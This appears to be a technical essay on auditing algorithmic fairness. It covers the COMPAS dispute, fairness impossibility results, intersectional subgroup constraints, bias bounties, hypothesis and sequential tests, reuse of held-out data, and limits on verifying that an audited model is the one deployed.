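In the dispute over COMPAS, ProPublica criticized a false positive rate that was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found support for both statements. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

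Chouldechova also calculated how the difference could affect sentences. Suppose a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence and the false positive rates are 0.25 and 0.083, as in the example. People in the first group who would never reoffend then serve about two months longer on average than such people in the second, because 12 × (0.25 − 0.083) ≈ 2.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration together with two "balance" conditions: people who have the outcome should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who lack it. Call those two averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

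p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

If x and y are the same in both groups but p differs, the equation holds only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. The researchers showed that approximate versions of the conditions also conflict, however the scores are computed, so disclosing the training objective would not remove the conflict.

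The standard-setter must therefore decide which kind of unfairness matters most. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". She considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions, but hard to justify when predicting reoffending. A legislature can make such distinctions without seeing any vendor's loss function.

The choice of outcome affects how severe the conflict is, because the base rates depend on it. Two groups might reach a sales quota at different rates but be equally likely to stay for two years. A standard that defined errors by two-year retention could then require both equal PPVs and equal error rates. In the COMPAS data, "reoffending" means a new arrest within two years, so differences in policing could make the base rates differ even if the groups behaved the same.

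### Combinations of groups

A standard-setter can also miss unfairness by comparing too few groups. Suppose a screener selects half of 400 applicants, as follows:

| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

The screener has an impact ratio of 1.0 by race and 1.0 by sex, but it selects 40% of Black women and 60% of Black men, a ratio of 0.67. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, describe an extreme version in which a classifier accepts every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. They found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

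One remedy is to apply the constraint to combinations of attributes as well. In their Brookings paper, Kearns and Roth give the example of a rule that the rate of false loan rejections for disabled Hispanic women over 55 may not exceed the rate for the whole population. But d yes-or-no attributes produce 2^d groups, which is 1,024 for ten attributes and more than a billion for 30.

The standard-setter cannot protect every conceivable group either, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore ask for a defined class of groups, such as all combinations of the listed protected attributes. To test such a constraint on selection rates, the auditor needs only each person's protected attributes and the model's decision, and need not know what other data the model uses, such as consumer records bought by a credit-scoring company.

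Their constraint weights each group by its size. For every group g in the class,

(share of the population in g) × |selection rate in g − overall selection rate| ≤ γ

For the Black women in the example, the left side is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025. If a group made up 1% of applicants and the screener rejected all of them, the left side would be 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.005. A tolerance γ of 0.01 would therefore rule out the moderate disadvantage to Black women but allow the total exclusion of the smaller group. Some allowance is unavoidable because a sample provides little information about very small groups. But whoever chooses γ also decides which minorities are too small for the constraint to protect.

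Searching a large class of groups is a hard computational problem because it amounts to searching for a rule that predicts the screener's decisions better than chance. For example, the rule "Black women get rejected and everyone else gets selected" predicts decisions from race and sex. It is right for 60 Black women and 160 other applicants, or 55% of the 400, while a coin toss would be right for 50%. Whenever a sizeable group has an unusual selection rate, membership of that group predicts decisions better than chance. Conversely, a rule that predicts decisions better than chance leads to a group with an unusual selection rate.

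Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfair subgroup is essentially equivalent to weak agnostic learning. The task is to find a rule slightly better than chance whenever a given class of rules contains a somewhat better one, without assuming that any rule in the class fits the data perfectly. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no method can always solve this problem in a reasonable time, even for simple classes such as combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

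That result concerns the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often do well on real data, and Kearns and colleagues used fast regression methods to search for unfair groups defined by weighted combinations of 18 protected attributes. An auditor can use the same methods. If the search finds an unfair subgroup, anyone can confirm it by calculating one selection rate, but a search that finds none may have missed one. A standard-setter that wants a definite pass or fail should therefore list the groups, or keep the class small enough to check every group in it.

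### Asking outsiders to name the groups

A short official list may leave out groups that the standard-setter did not think of. One way to find them is a bias bounty, a contest that pays outsiders to report biases, modelled on the bounties software firms pay for security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found only five programmes, all launched by American organisations between 2021 and 2024. They were time-limited contests with prize pools of $7,000 to $24,000.

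Twitter ran the first algorithmic bias bounty in 2021, on a tool for cropping images. Entrants received the model and its code and had one week to look for harms. The judges gave more points for harms that affected more users. The Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, objected that this discouraged people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Kearns and colleagues' weighting by group size has a similar effect.

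*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a bias bounty without human judges. A participant submits a pair (g, h), where g picks out a group and h is a model that makes fewer errors on that group than the existing model f. The participant must supply h because it shows that f can be improved on the group, which might otherwise just be hard to predict. The organizer checks the claim on held-out data. If it holds up, the updated model uses h for members of g and f for everyone else. If an update increases errors on a group from an earlier accepted submission, the procedure restores the best previous model for that group.

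The organizer accepts a pair only if the group's share of the population times the reduction in its error exceeds some threshold, say 0.01. Each acceptance then lowers the overall error rate by more than 0.01. The error rate can't start above 1, so there can be no more than 100 acceptances, and the organizer can cap the total prize money in advance.

In a test of this approach, 83 students in 36 teams worked with census data. One successful team cut the overall error from 28.0% to 16.7% with 15 accepted groups. Separate models for men and women accounted for nearly all of the gain. A later group, people over 30 working without pay in a family business, made up 0.2% of the population, and its error rate fell from 22.6% to 14.5%. Teams that combined their own judgement with automated searches did better than teams that relied on automation alone.

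In *Diversified Ensembling*, Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues (2024) ran a larger trial with 45 student teams. The organizers accepted 20 of the 6,914 submissions. The combined model was slightly better than any single team's.

These contests cannot correct for people missing from the data or for features that nobody collected. They also fit poorly with a secret objective, because participants cannot build a better h unless they know which outcome the model predicts and how the organizer scores errors. And they reward lower error within a group, which is different from equal treatment across groups. A standard-setter could instead, without revealing anything about the objective, invite people to submit only g and have the auditor compare that group's selection rate with those of other groups.

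### Asking people which cases are alike

Outsiders can also supply judgements about individuals. The Lipschitz condition, which requires that similar people receive similar scores, needs a metric of how similar any two people are. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* suggests that a panel of experts could rate the similarity of a small sample of pairs, since specifying the metric for every pair may be infeasible. Such a sample cannot guarantee that the condition holds for every pair, because without assumptions about the metric, the ratings give no information about any particular unrated pair.

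The paper therefore proposes a weaker condition, metric multifairness. The standard-setter names a collection of sets of pairs, such as pairs of nurses from different ethnic groups. In each set S, the average difference between the two scores may not exceed the average distance by more than a tolerance τ:

average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over S ≤ average of d(x, x′) over S + τ

Averages are much easier to estimate than individual distances. The number of scored pairs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, provided no set is too rare. But the guarantee for individuals is looser. If scores range from −1 to 1, the average distance in a set is 0.01, and τ is 0.01, then for at least 90% of the pairs the two scores differ by at most the pair's own distance plus 0.2.

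People find numerical distances hard to judge, so Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) asked a simpler question in *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*. They showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each from the COMPAS data, without saying who had reoffended, and asked whether the two defendants in each pair should receive the same prediction. The students said yes for 1,432 pairs in total. The researchers then looked for the most accurate model consistent with each student's choices.

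Under some students' ideas of fairness, the model could become much fairer with only slightly more errors, while under others every gain in fairness brought a proportionate loss of accuracy. The number of pairs a student named explained only part of this difference. Among students who named about 16 pairs, the error rate at one intermediate tolerance varied by nearly eight percentage points. For comparison, the unconstrained model had an error rate of 32%, and random predictions would have had 50%.

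These students were not defendants or judges, and Jung and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about COMPAS from their answers. But the members of a real panel would probably disagree with each other too. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that participants in crowdsourced studies of moral judgements often disagree. A standard-setter that consults a panel still has to choose its members and decide how to combine their answers. Jung and colleagues' method weights each pair by the share of people who want it treated alike, and allows a limited total of violations.

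### Setting a limit without knowing its cost

A standard-setter that does not know the training objective L cannot calculate how much its constraint will burden the developer. In the earlier example, equalizing the hiring tool's error rates led to ten more wasted interviews per 1,000 applicants. That is a small burden if each interview is a ten-minute call, but a much larger one if the employer flies candidates in to spend a day with its managers.

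Some researchers assume that regulators can see this trade-off. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that nobody can make fairer without making them worse in some other respect. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (2023) says that a regulator would ideally use the frontier to choose limits that are good for society and technically feasible. *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2024) assumes that the regulators and the model builder know a frontier between privacy, fairness and usefulness in advance. An outside body cannot draw the frontier between fairness and L if L is secret, so it might set a lax limit where a strict one would barely have worsened L, or one so strict that it makes the product useless.

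The objection is weaker when the question is whether any model can comply. A model that gives everyone the same decision has equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups, so those constraints can always be met, though that model is useless. A standard that also required equal positive predictive values would rule out every imperfect model whenever base rates differed, but the standard-setter could discover this from the base rates alone.

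The usual reply to the cost objection is that developers can report their costs or contest the tolerance. Something like this happened with Meta, whose 2022 settlement with the Justice Department left the numerical targets open. In January 2023 the department told the court that the two sides had agreed on them. The agreement required Meta to meet the targets in stages and extended the settlement to June 2026.

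Negotiation does not ensure that a cost estimate is right. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* tested Meta's system with real ads. The system reduced variance but raised the price advertisers paid for each person reached. The paper's method lowered advertisers' costs and reached more users in every group. The extra cost came from how Meta met the constraint, not from the constraint itself.

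A developer's report of how much it loses by complying is at best an upper limit, since a better method might comply with a smaller loss. The developer also has a reason to exaggerate the loss. Regulators may find it hard to check the figures because few of their staff, as Kearns and Roth point out, have training in AI, computer science or statistics. The experiments on Meta's ads show that outsiders can measure some effects of complying, such as the change in how many people an ad reaches, without knowing the objective.

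The burden on the developer itself is harder to verify. To show that a limit is too strict, the developer would have to tell the regulator how much the limit worsens the model's performance on the measure the developer cares about. That would reveal at least part of the training objective. A developer that wants to keep the whole objective secret would have to accept the limit or contest it on other grounds.

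## What a test on held-out data can establish

An auditor with a written constraint and black-box access can test the model on only some of the people it will evaluate. Premise 3 is that a sample held out from training can show whether the constraint holds for all of them. Suppose for now that the developer submits the model it sells and does not tamper with its answers. The auditor still faces several problems, beginning with chance variation in the sample.

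### What 1,000 applicants can show

The auditor of the hiring tool found selection rates of 30% and 24% among 500 applicants from each group, a ratio of 0.80. A different 1,000 applicants would have given different figures. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.

For a ratio, statisticians usually work with natural logarithms. The standard error of the logged ratio, which measures the typical size of the chance error, depends on the two selection rates and on the numbers selected (120 and 150):

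√[(1 − 0.24)/120 + (1 − 0.30)/150] = √0.0110 = 0.105

The interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate:

ln 0.80 ± 1.96 × 0.105 = −0.223 ± 0.206, or −0.429 to −0.018

Converted back from logarithms, the range is 0.65 to 0.98, so the tool may select people from group B at anywhere from about two-thirds of group A's rate to almost the same rate.

Error rates are harder to estimate precisely because fewer people count towards them. In each group, the tool rejected 40% of the applicants who would have reached the quota, but this is based on 200 people in group A and 160 in group B. The measured difference is zero, with a 95% interval of about −10 to +10 percentage points.

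The screener gives the same application the same score every time, so all of this uncertainty comes from which applicants happen to be in the audit set. Auditors who overlook this can miscalculate the uncertainty. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) examines a common audit method that fits a regression to a company's prices and treats whatever the regression fails to explain as random noise, although a pricing algorithm has no such noise. On quotes from 34 Illinois car insurers, the standard formula produced standard errors that were too large or too small by a factor of up to 2.6. With that formula, the test flagged no insurer for using a rating variable as a stand-in for race. With the corrected formula, the test found a statistically significant effect at all 34 insurers, and the effect exceeded the researchers' size threshold at 16 of them.

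### Who has to prove what

In a hypothesis test, the auditor presumes a claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the data would be surprising if the claim were true. The hiring tool's measured ratio of 0.80 is no evidence that its true ratio is either above or below 0.80, so the tool passes if the auditor presumes a true ratio of at least 0.80 and does not pass if the auditor presumes a lower one. Cen and Alur note that the choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof.

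When an audit presumes compliance, failing to find unfairness does not show that a tool is fair. Suppose a tool's true selection rates are 30% and 21%, a ratio of 0.70. An auditor who has data on 500 applicants per group and accepts a 5% risk of wrongly accusing a tool exactly at the limit would detect the violation only about one time in three. With only 50 applicants per group, a tool could select 15 people from group A and six from group B, a ratio of 0.40, and the auditor still could not reject the presumption of compliance. A firm that benefits from this presumption therefore has an incentive to hand over as little data as possible.

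Huang and Hooker put the burden of proof on the firm with equivalence testing, a method drug companies use to show regulators that two medicines are equivalent. The model passes only if the confidence interval lies entirely within the tolerated range, and fails only if the interval lies entirely outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass and should lead the auditor to collect more data.

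Suppose the auditor applies this rule to the hiring tool, with a minimum ratio of 0.80 and a 5% risk of error on each side, and the tool selects 150 of the 500 applicants from group A. The tool passes if it selects at least 142 applicants from group B and fails if it selects 99 or fewer. Any number from 100 to 141, including the actual 120, is inconclusive.

A regulator may also want an early warning of a possible violation rather than a formal finding. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes certifying a violation, where a false accusation is the worse mistake, from screening, where missing a violation is worse. In large samples, its certification test wrongly finds a violation at a rate the auditor chooses, such as 5%, when a model is exactly at the limit, and almost never when the model is safely inside it. Its screening tests detect more violations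 but raise more false alarms near the limit. If a standard sets a tolerance but no presumption or error rate, the auditor has to choose them and might do so after seeing the data, whereas Huang and Hooker want them all fixed beforehand.

### How many people an audit needs

If the firm has to prove compliance, a good model can fail for lack of data. Suppose the hiring tool's true selection rates are 30% and 27%, so that its true ratio is 0.90. The auditor wants at most a 5% chance of passing a tool whose true ratio is 0.80 or lower, and an 80% chance of passing this one. These two requirements correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 on the standard normal curve. The number of people needed in each group is

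n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [0.70/0.30 + 0.73/0.27] / [ln(0.90/0.80)]²

The first factor is 6.18, the sum in brackets is 5.04, and the denominator is 0.1178² = 0.0139. The result is about 2,250 people per group, or 4,500 in all. With only 500 per group, the tool would pass about 32% of the time.

The number depends heavily on how close the tool is to the limit and on how selective it is:

| True selection rates | True ratio | People needed per group |
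|---|---|---|
| 30% and 30% | 1.00 | 580 |
| 30% and 27% | 0.90 | 2,250 |
| 30% and 25.5% | 0.85 | 8,840 |
| 3% and 2.7% | 0.90 | 30,500 |

No sample, however large, can reliably show that a tool with a true ratio of exactly 0.80 exceeds 0.80. A developer who has to prove compliance must therefore aim well above the written limit, and a firm with few applicants must aim higher still because its audit sample is smaller.

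### Many groups at once

The calculations so far compare two groups. If an auditor runs 50 independent tests, one for each group, and each has a 5% risk of a false alarm, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even if the model treats every group alike. The usual correction is to require stronger evidence for each group, but when the groups overlap, as women, Black women and Black women under 25 do, the auditor then needs more data than necessary to detect a real difference.

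Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, calculate bounds for a collection of groups that hold simultaneously with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their method repeatedly resamples the audit set with replacement and records the largest estimation error across groups in each sample, scaled for group size. The 95th percentile of these errors sets the margin for every group, with wider margins for smaller groups. The auditor needs only the model's outputs on held-out cases, each person's groups and, where the measure requires it, the outcome. The method also works for some infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range.

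Cherian and Candès treat certifying and flagging differently because they consider a false certificate worse than a false flag. Their method keeps the chance of issuing any false certificate at or below a level the auditor chooses, such as 5%, but when the auditor flags groups for follow-up, it limits only the expected share of flags that are wrong.

They tried both on the COMPAS data. Allowing 10% of flags to be wrong, they looked for groups whose false positive rate was at least five percentage points above the average. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and among Black defendants the high false positive rates were concentrated in the young. They also established, with 90% confidence, that Black defendants rated high-risk were at least 1.87 percentage points more likely to reoffend than white defendants with that rating. This supports part of the defence made by the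 tool's developer, Northpointe, but the same method flagged women as a group whose high-risk ratings were less accurate than average.

These guarantees are exact only for very large samples. In one simulation, the risk of issuing any false certificate was meant to be 10%, but it was actually 14.5% with 100 held-out cases, 17% with 400 and 9.5% with 1,600. In another, the method certified only 15% of the groups that should have been certified when it had 100 cases, and 71% when it had 1,600.

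No method can learn much about a group from a handful of its members. A group that makes up 2% of an audit set of 1,000 has 20 members. If the tool selects five of them, the 95% interval for the group's selection rate runs from roughly 6% to 44%. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that even with cleverly chosen test cases and an honest model owner, the number of queries must grow with the complexity of the comparisons. Apart from this need for data, searching for unfair subgroups is computationally difficult.

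### Checking while the tool is in use

An ordinary test requires the auditor to fix the number of applicants in advance and look at the result once. An auditor monitoring a tool in daily use would prefer to check as decisions come in and stop once the evidence is strong enough, but every extra check is another chance of a false alarm. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023) repeated an ordinary test on each new batch of data without correcting for the repeated checks, and flagged fair models as unfair far more often than the test's stated error rate.

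Their alternative treats the audit as a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the hiring tool is fair and starts with $1. In each round, the auditor draws one applicant from each group, and the gambler multiplies her money by

1 + λ(a − b)

where a is 1 if the tool selects the applicant from group A and 0 if it does not, and b is the same for group B. She chooses λ before seeing the decisions. With λ at 0.5, she gains half her money if the tool selects only the group A applicant, loses half if it selects only the group B applicant, and otherwise keeps what she has.

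If the two selection rates are equal, no betting strategy gives the auditor an expected profit. By Ville's inequality, the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. She can therefore check after every round, stop when she has $20, and still have no more than a 5% risk of making a false accusation. If the true rates are 30% and 24%, the best λ is about 0.15, and an auditor who knew this from the start would need about 660 pairs of applicants on average. A real auditor would need more pairs because she has to work out λ along the way.

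Tolerating some gap makes the test take much longer. Chugg and colleagues proved that the expected number of rounds grows at most roughly in proportion to 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the true gap and ε is the tolerated gap. For a true gap of 0.06, that expression is about 280 with no tolerance and 10,000 with a tolerance of 0.05, 36 times as much.

The gambler can expose an unfair tool, but her failure to reach $20 does not show that the tool is fair, because the gap may be too small to have shown yet. An auditor who wants evidence of compliance needs the gambler to bet instead that the gap is smaller than the tolerance.

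### A safety test inside the training process

The developer can also run a held-out test itself, as part of training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, call a training method "Seldonian", after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels, if it keeps to limits that someone else has specified. That person supplies a measure of bad behaviour g and an acceptable risk δ (delta). The method must then ensure that

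Pr(g(model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over random draws of the data. A typical Seldonian method splits the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that does well on the developer's own objective and seems likely to pass the test. It then tests the candidate on the other part and returns it only if the test shows with enough confidence that g ≤ 0. Otherwise, even if the result is merely inconclusive, it returns "no solution found". Whoever writes g does not need to know the objective, so a standard-setter can write g and leave the objective to the developer.

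Thomas and colleagues used records of 43,303 Brazilian students to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's. The Seldonian methods kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with a probability of about 95%. A second experiment predicted whether a student's average would exceed 3.0, and the researchers imposed five fairness definitions in turn. Only the Seldonian methods reliably enforced all five, with little loss of accuracy.

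The guarantee does not ensure a useful result. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) points out that a method that always returns "no solution found" satisfies it trivially. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an early version of this work, explains that the guarantee also depends on keeping the test data away from the process that chooses the candidate, which could otherwise bias the test. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) warns of a related problem in its own method, within the first half of the data. Checking one candidate after another against the same data makes each look more likely to pass than it is, so the method widens the margin to compensate.

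A Seldonian method certifies only the model it returns. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that such a method cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. But an outside auditor can apply just the method's safety test to any finished model, as long as the test data played no part in training. A developer that keeps its training data secret can't easily prove that the test data wasn't used. The auditor can avoid this problem by testing on data from people who applied after the developer finished training.

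### How an audit set wears out

If a developer keeps changing and resubmitting a hiring tool that fails the audit, it will eventually pass by chance, even if the auditor tests it on new applicants each time. Suppose the auditor passes any tool whose measured ratio of selection rates is at least 0.80. A tool that selects 30% of one group and 21.6% of the other has a true ratio of 0.72, but it has about a one in six chance of passing an audit with 500 people per group. In five independent attempts at that same true ratio, its chance of passing at least once is 60%. The auditor can compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each new attempt.

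Reusing the same applicants is also a problem because the developer can learn from the results. Reuse would matter little if the developer had listed all its candidate models before the first test. By a standard inequality, 1,000 people are enough to estimate one model's selection rate to within five percentage points with about 99% probability, and 2,000 are enough for 100 listed models at once. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) proves a similar result for the gap between two groups' selection rates, with a sample size that grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. These guarantees no longer hold once the developer designs its next model in response to the last score.

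*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how reusing held-out data can mislead even an honest analyst. The experiment used data on 20,000 imaginary people, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. Half the people were put in a held-out set. The analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was 63% accurate on the held-out set, but its true accuracy was 50% because the labels were random. The held-out score was too high because the analyst had used the held-out data both to choose the attributes and to test the classifier.

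The researchers' remedy, Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out data. For each question, such as the tool's selection rate in group B, it compares the answer on the training data with the answer on the held-out data. If the two are close, it returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. In the coin-toss experiment, Thresholdout prevented the overfitting.

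The developer could supply the first estimate of each group's selection rate, which need not come from the training data, without revealing that data or the objective. The auditor would then either let the estimate stand or correct it. In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided few of the estimates are wrong. But the constants in the proof are so large that 100 questions, with at most ten corrections, an error of at most five percentage points and 95% confidence, would require held-out data on about 55 million people. Dwork and colleagues did not intend these constants for direct use, and their experiment used much looser settings.

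Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied contests in which teams repeatedly submit models to be scored on the same hidden data. Their method announces a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose the score is the hiring tool's false negative rate in group B, the best so far is 0.40 and the step is 0.05. If the next version scores 0.37, the auditor repeats 0.40, but if it scores 0.33, the auditor announces 0.35, rounding to the nearest step. The score can improve only about 20 times before reaching zero, so the developer learns little however often it submits.

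With k submissions and n people, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while the error from announcing every score can grow with the square root of k. For 100 submissions and a step of 0.05, the theorem requires about 40,000 people to guarantee an error below 0.10 with 95% confidence. The theorem covers only the best score so far, so an auditor could not use it to certify a different model that the developer preferred to sell.

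Later work found further limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) showed that if one participant has several accounts, the sample must grow in proportion to the number of accounts. Vendors that pooled their results from a shared audit set would be similar to one participant with several accounts. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) covered scores on several criteria at once. With a fixed number of criteria, the required sample still grows only with the logarithm of k, but if the number of criteria grows with the logarithm of k, the sample must grow with the square root of k. A constraint with separate scores for dozens of subgroups could lose much of the Ladder's advantage.

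The simplest protection is to tell the developer only whether it passed, because a developer that has heard only "fail" has learned very little about the audit set. *TAME* (2026) gives a formula for this case, developed for AI systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves and keep those that pass a test. With 500 people in each of two groups, a single test estimates both selection rates to within 6.6 percentage points with 95% confidence. If the auditor allows 20 attempts and replaces the audit set after the first pass, the margin grows to 10.2 points. Bringing it back to 6.6 would take about 1,190 people per group. The drawback is that a developer that fails does not know how close it came to passing. An auditor who publishes the ratio of the two selection rates loses this protection.

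It is uncertain how much of this matters in practice. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) notes that real benchmarks often show less overfitting than worst-case theory predicts. For selection rates, the auditor can also avoid the problem easily by collecting new applications. For error rates, the auditor would have to wait a year to see each new group's first-year sales.

### When the applicants differ from the sample

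A large, unused audit set can still give the wrong answer if it represents the wrong people. Suppose the tool selects 60% of experienced applicants from either group, but only 20% of inexperienced applicants from group A and 12% from group B. The same tool then has two very different ratios:

| Share of each group with experience | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
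| 50% (audit set) | 40% | 36% | 0.90 |
| 10% (actual applicants) | 24% | 16.8% | 0.70 |

An auditor who knows both shares can correct for the difference by weighting each experienced applicant in the audit set by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each inexperienced one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Chugg and colleagues build such weights into their betting test and allow for some uncertainty about the true population. This makes the test slower. Weighting cannot correct for a kind of applicant who is missing from the sample. The auditor also has to know which characteristics matter, which is harder without knowing how the model works.

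The applicants may also change after the audit. A recession could bring in more experienced people, or an employer could start recruiting at different colleges. A certificate based on last year's applicants does not cover the new ones, even if the developer has not changed the model. Chugg and colleagues' test can run continuously, and they proved that it will eventually detect a gap that opens and stays open. In a trial on census data, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds, and the test detected the change while keeping false alarms at the intended rate. The test may miss a gap that opens and then closes.

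Updates to the model also call for repeated testing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a study of language models that organizations use through an outside provider, recommends a new audit after any notice of a new version. But the comparison between old and new results is uncertain. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that a procedure can give both more conclusive verdicts and more wrong ones.

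### When nobody recorded race or sex

The auditor has to know each person's group, but many applications do not ask for it. An auditor can estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Meta did with BISG. Huang and Hooker cite earlier work showing that using estimated race biases the measured gap. A larger sample does not remove this bias.

When an auditor has to guess which group people belong to, random mistakes make unfairness look smaller. Suppose a tool selects 30% of group A and 21% of group B, so the true ratio of selection rates is 0.70, and the auditor assigns a random 20% of each group to the other. If the groups are the same size, the measured selection rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 21% = 28.2% for people labelled A and 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 30% = 22.8% for people labelled B. The measured ratio is 0.81, so a tool that violates the four-fifths rule appears to meet it.

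Mistakes in group labels that are not random can instead make a disparity look larger. The original tool selects 150 of 500 applicants from group A and 120 of 500 from group B. Suppose 100 members of group B live in neighbourhoods where most people belong to group A, so the auditor mislabels them as A. Suppose also that the tool favours these addresses and selects 40 of the 100. The auditor then counts 190 selected out of 600 for group A and 80 out of 400 for group B, and measures a ratio of 0.63 when the true ratio is 0.80.

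Huang and Hooker had no information on any customer's race, so as a rough substitute they compared ZIP codes where at least half the residents were not white with all the others. All 34 insurers failed their test of equal prices for comparable risk, charging $34 to $158 a year more in the minority ZIP codes. The researchers present this as an illustration of their method, not a definitive audit of any insurer, and the industry has disputed whether the underlying data measure each insurer's risk properly.

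If the mistakes are random and the auditor knows how common they are, the auditor can calculate the true rates from the measured ones. For example, with an error rate of 20%, measured rates of 28.2% and 22.8% correspond to true rates of 30% and 21%. To learn the error rate, the auditor needs some people whose group is known for certain, for example because they reported it themselves. Those people must also be typical of the rest, including in how the tool treats them.

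## Whether the model tested is the model in use

Testing on held-out data can inform an auditor only about the model the auditor queried. Premise 4 is that the same model then scores real applicants. A developer can pass an audit with behaviour that its users never see. The premise can also fail without bad intent. A vendor may retrain its hiring tool every quarter, sell a customized version to a large client, or let each employer set its own cut-off. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook.

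A one-off test does not control the model's later versions, its settings at each customer, or its decisions about people outside the audit set.

### How far a model can move after a test

An auditor who keeps the audit set can put the same applications to the tool a year later and compare the answers. A developer that wants to keep its certificate then has to leave those answers unchanged, but it can change all the others. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, worked out how much protection this gives. They considered every model that agrees with the recorded answers and measured the spread between the largest and smallest demographic parity gaps among them. If the developer's type of model is flexible enough to reproduce any pattern of decisions, then

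spread = 2 − (share of group A tested + share of group B tested)

The gap can range from −1, where the tool selects everyone in group B and no one in group A, to +1, where it does the reverse, so the spread is 2 before the auditor tests anyone. If the tool will score 10,000 people from each group and the auditor tests 500 of each, the spread falls only to 2 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 1.9.

The formula depends on how many people the auditor tests in each group, but not on which people they are. With such a flexible model, the answer for one applicant carries no information about the answer for another. So no method of choosing the questions can beat random sampling, even if the auditor uses earlier answers to pick each question. Earlier work had shown that an auditor who knows the type of model might need fewer questions, but had tried this only with linear models on small data sets. In experiments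 on common types of model, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues found that the more flexible types were harder to audit in this sense. They hope the result will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

A random sample of 1,000 applicants gives a sound estimate of the gap between groups for the model tested, but it puts almost no limit on how large the gap could be for a model that replaces it.

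Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much a replacement could widen the gap. After the auditor has checked B cases, the gap can still grow by at least

(N − B) / s_max

Here s_max is the size of the larger group. N is the number of people whose result would widen the gap if the developer reversed it, namely everyone the tool rejects in the favoured group and everyone it selects in the other.

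Suppose 10,000 people from each group apply, and the tool selects 30% of group A and 24% of group B. It rejects 7,000 people in group A and selects 2,400 in group B, so N is 9,400. If the auditor checks 1,000 cases, the bound is (9,400 − 1,000)/10,000 = 0.84, so the gap could rise from 0.06 to 0.90. This assumes the best case, in which all 1,000 checked cases are among the 9,400. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include only about 470 of them, so the gap could rise by about 0.89.

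These figures describe the worst case, in which the developer has an unlimited choice of models and aims only to widen the gap. To reach a gap of 0.90, the tool might have to select 9,500 people from group A and 500 from group B. An employer that wanted to interview about a quarter of its applicants would have no use for such a tool and would notice the change at once.

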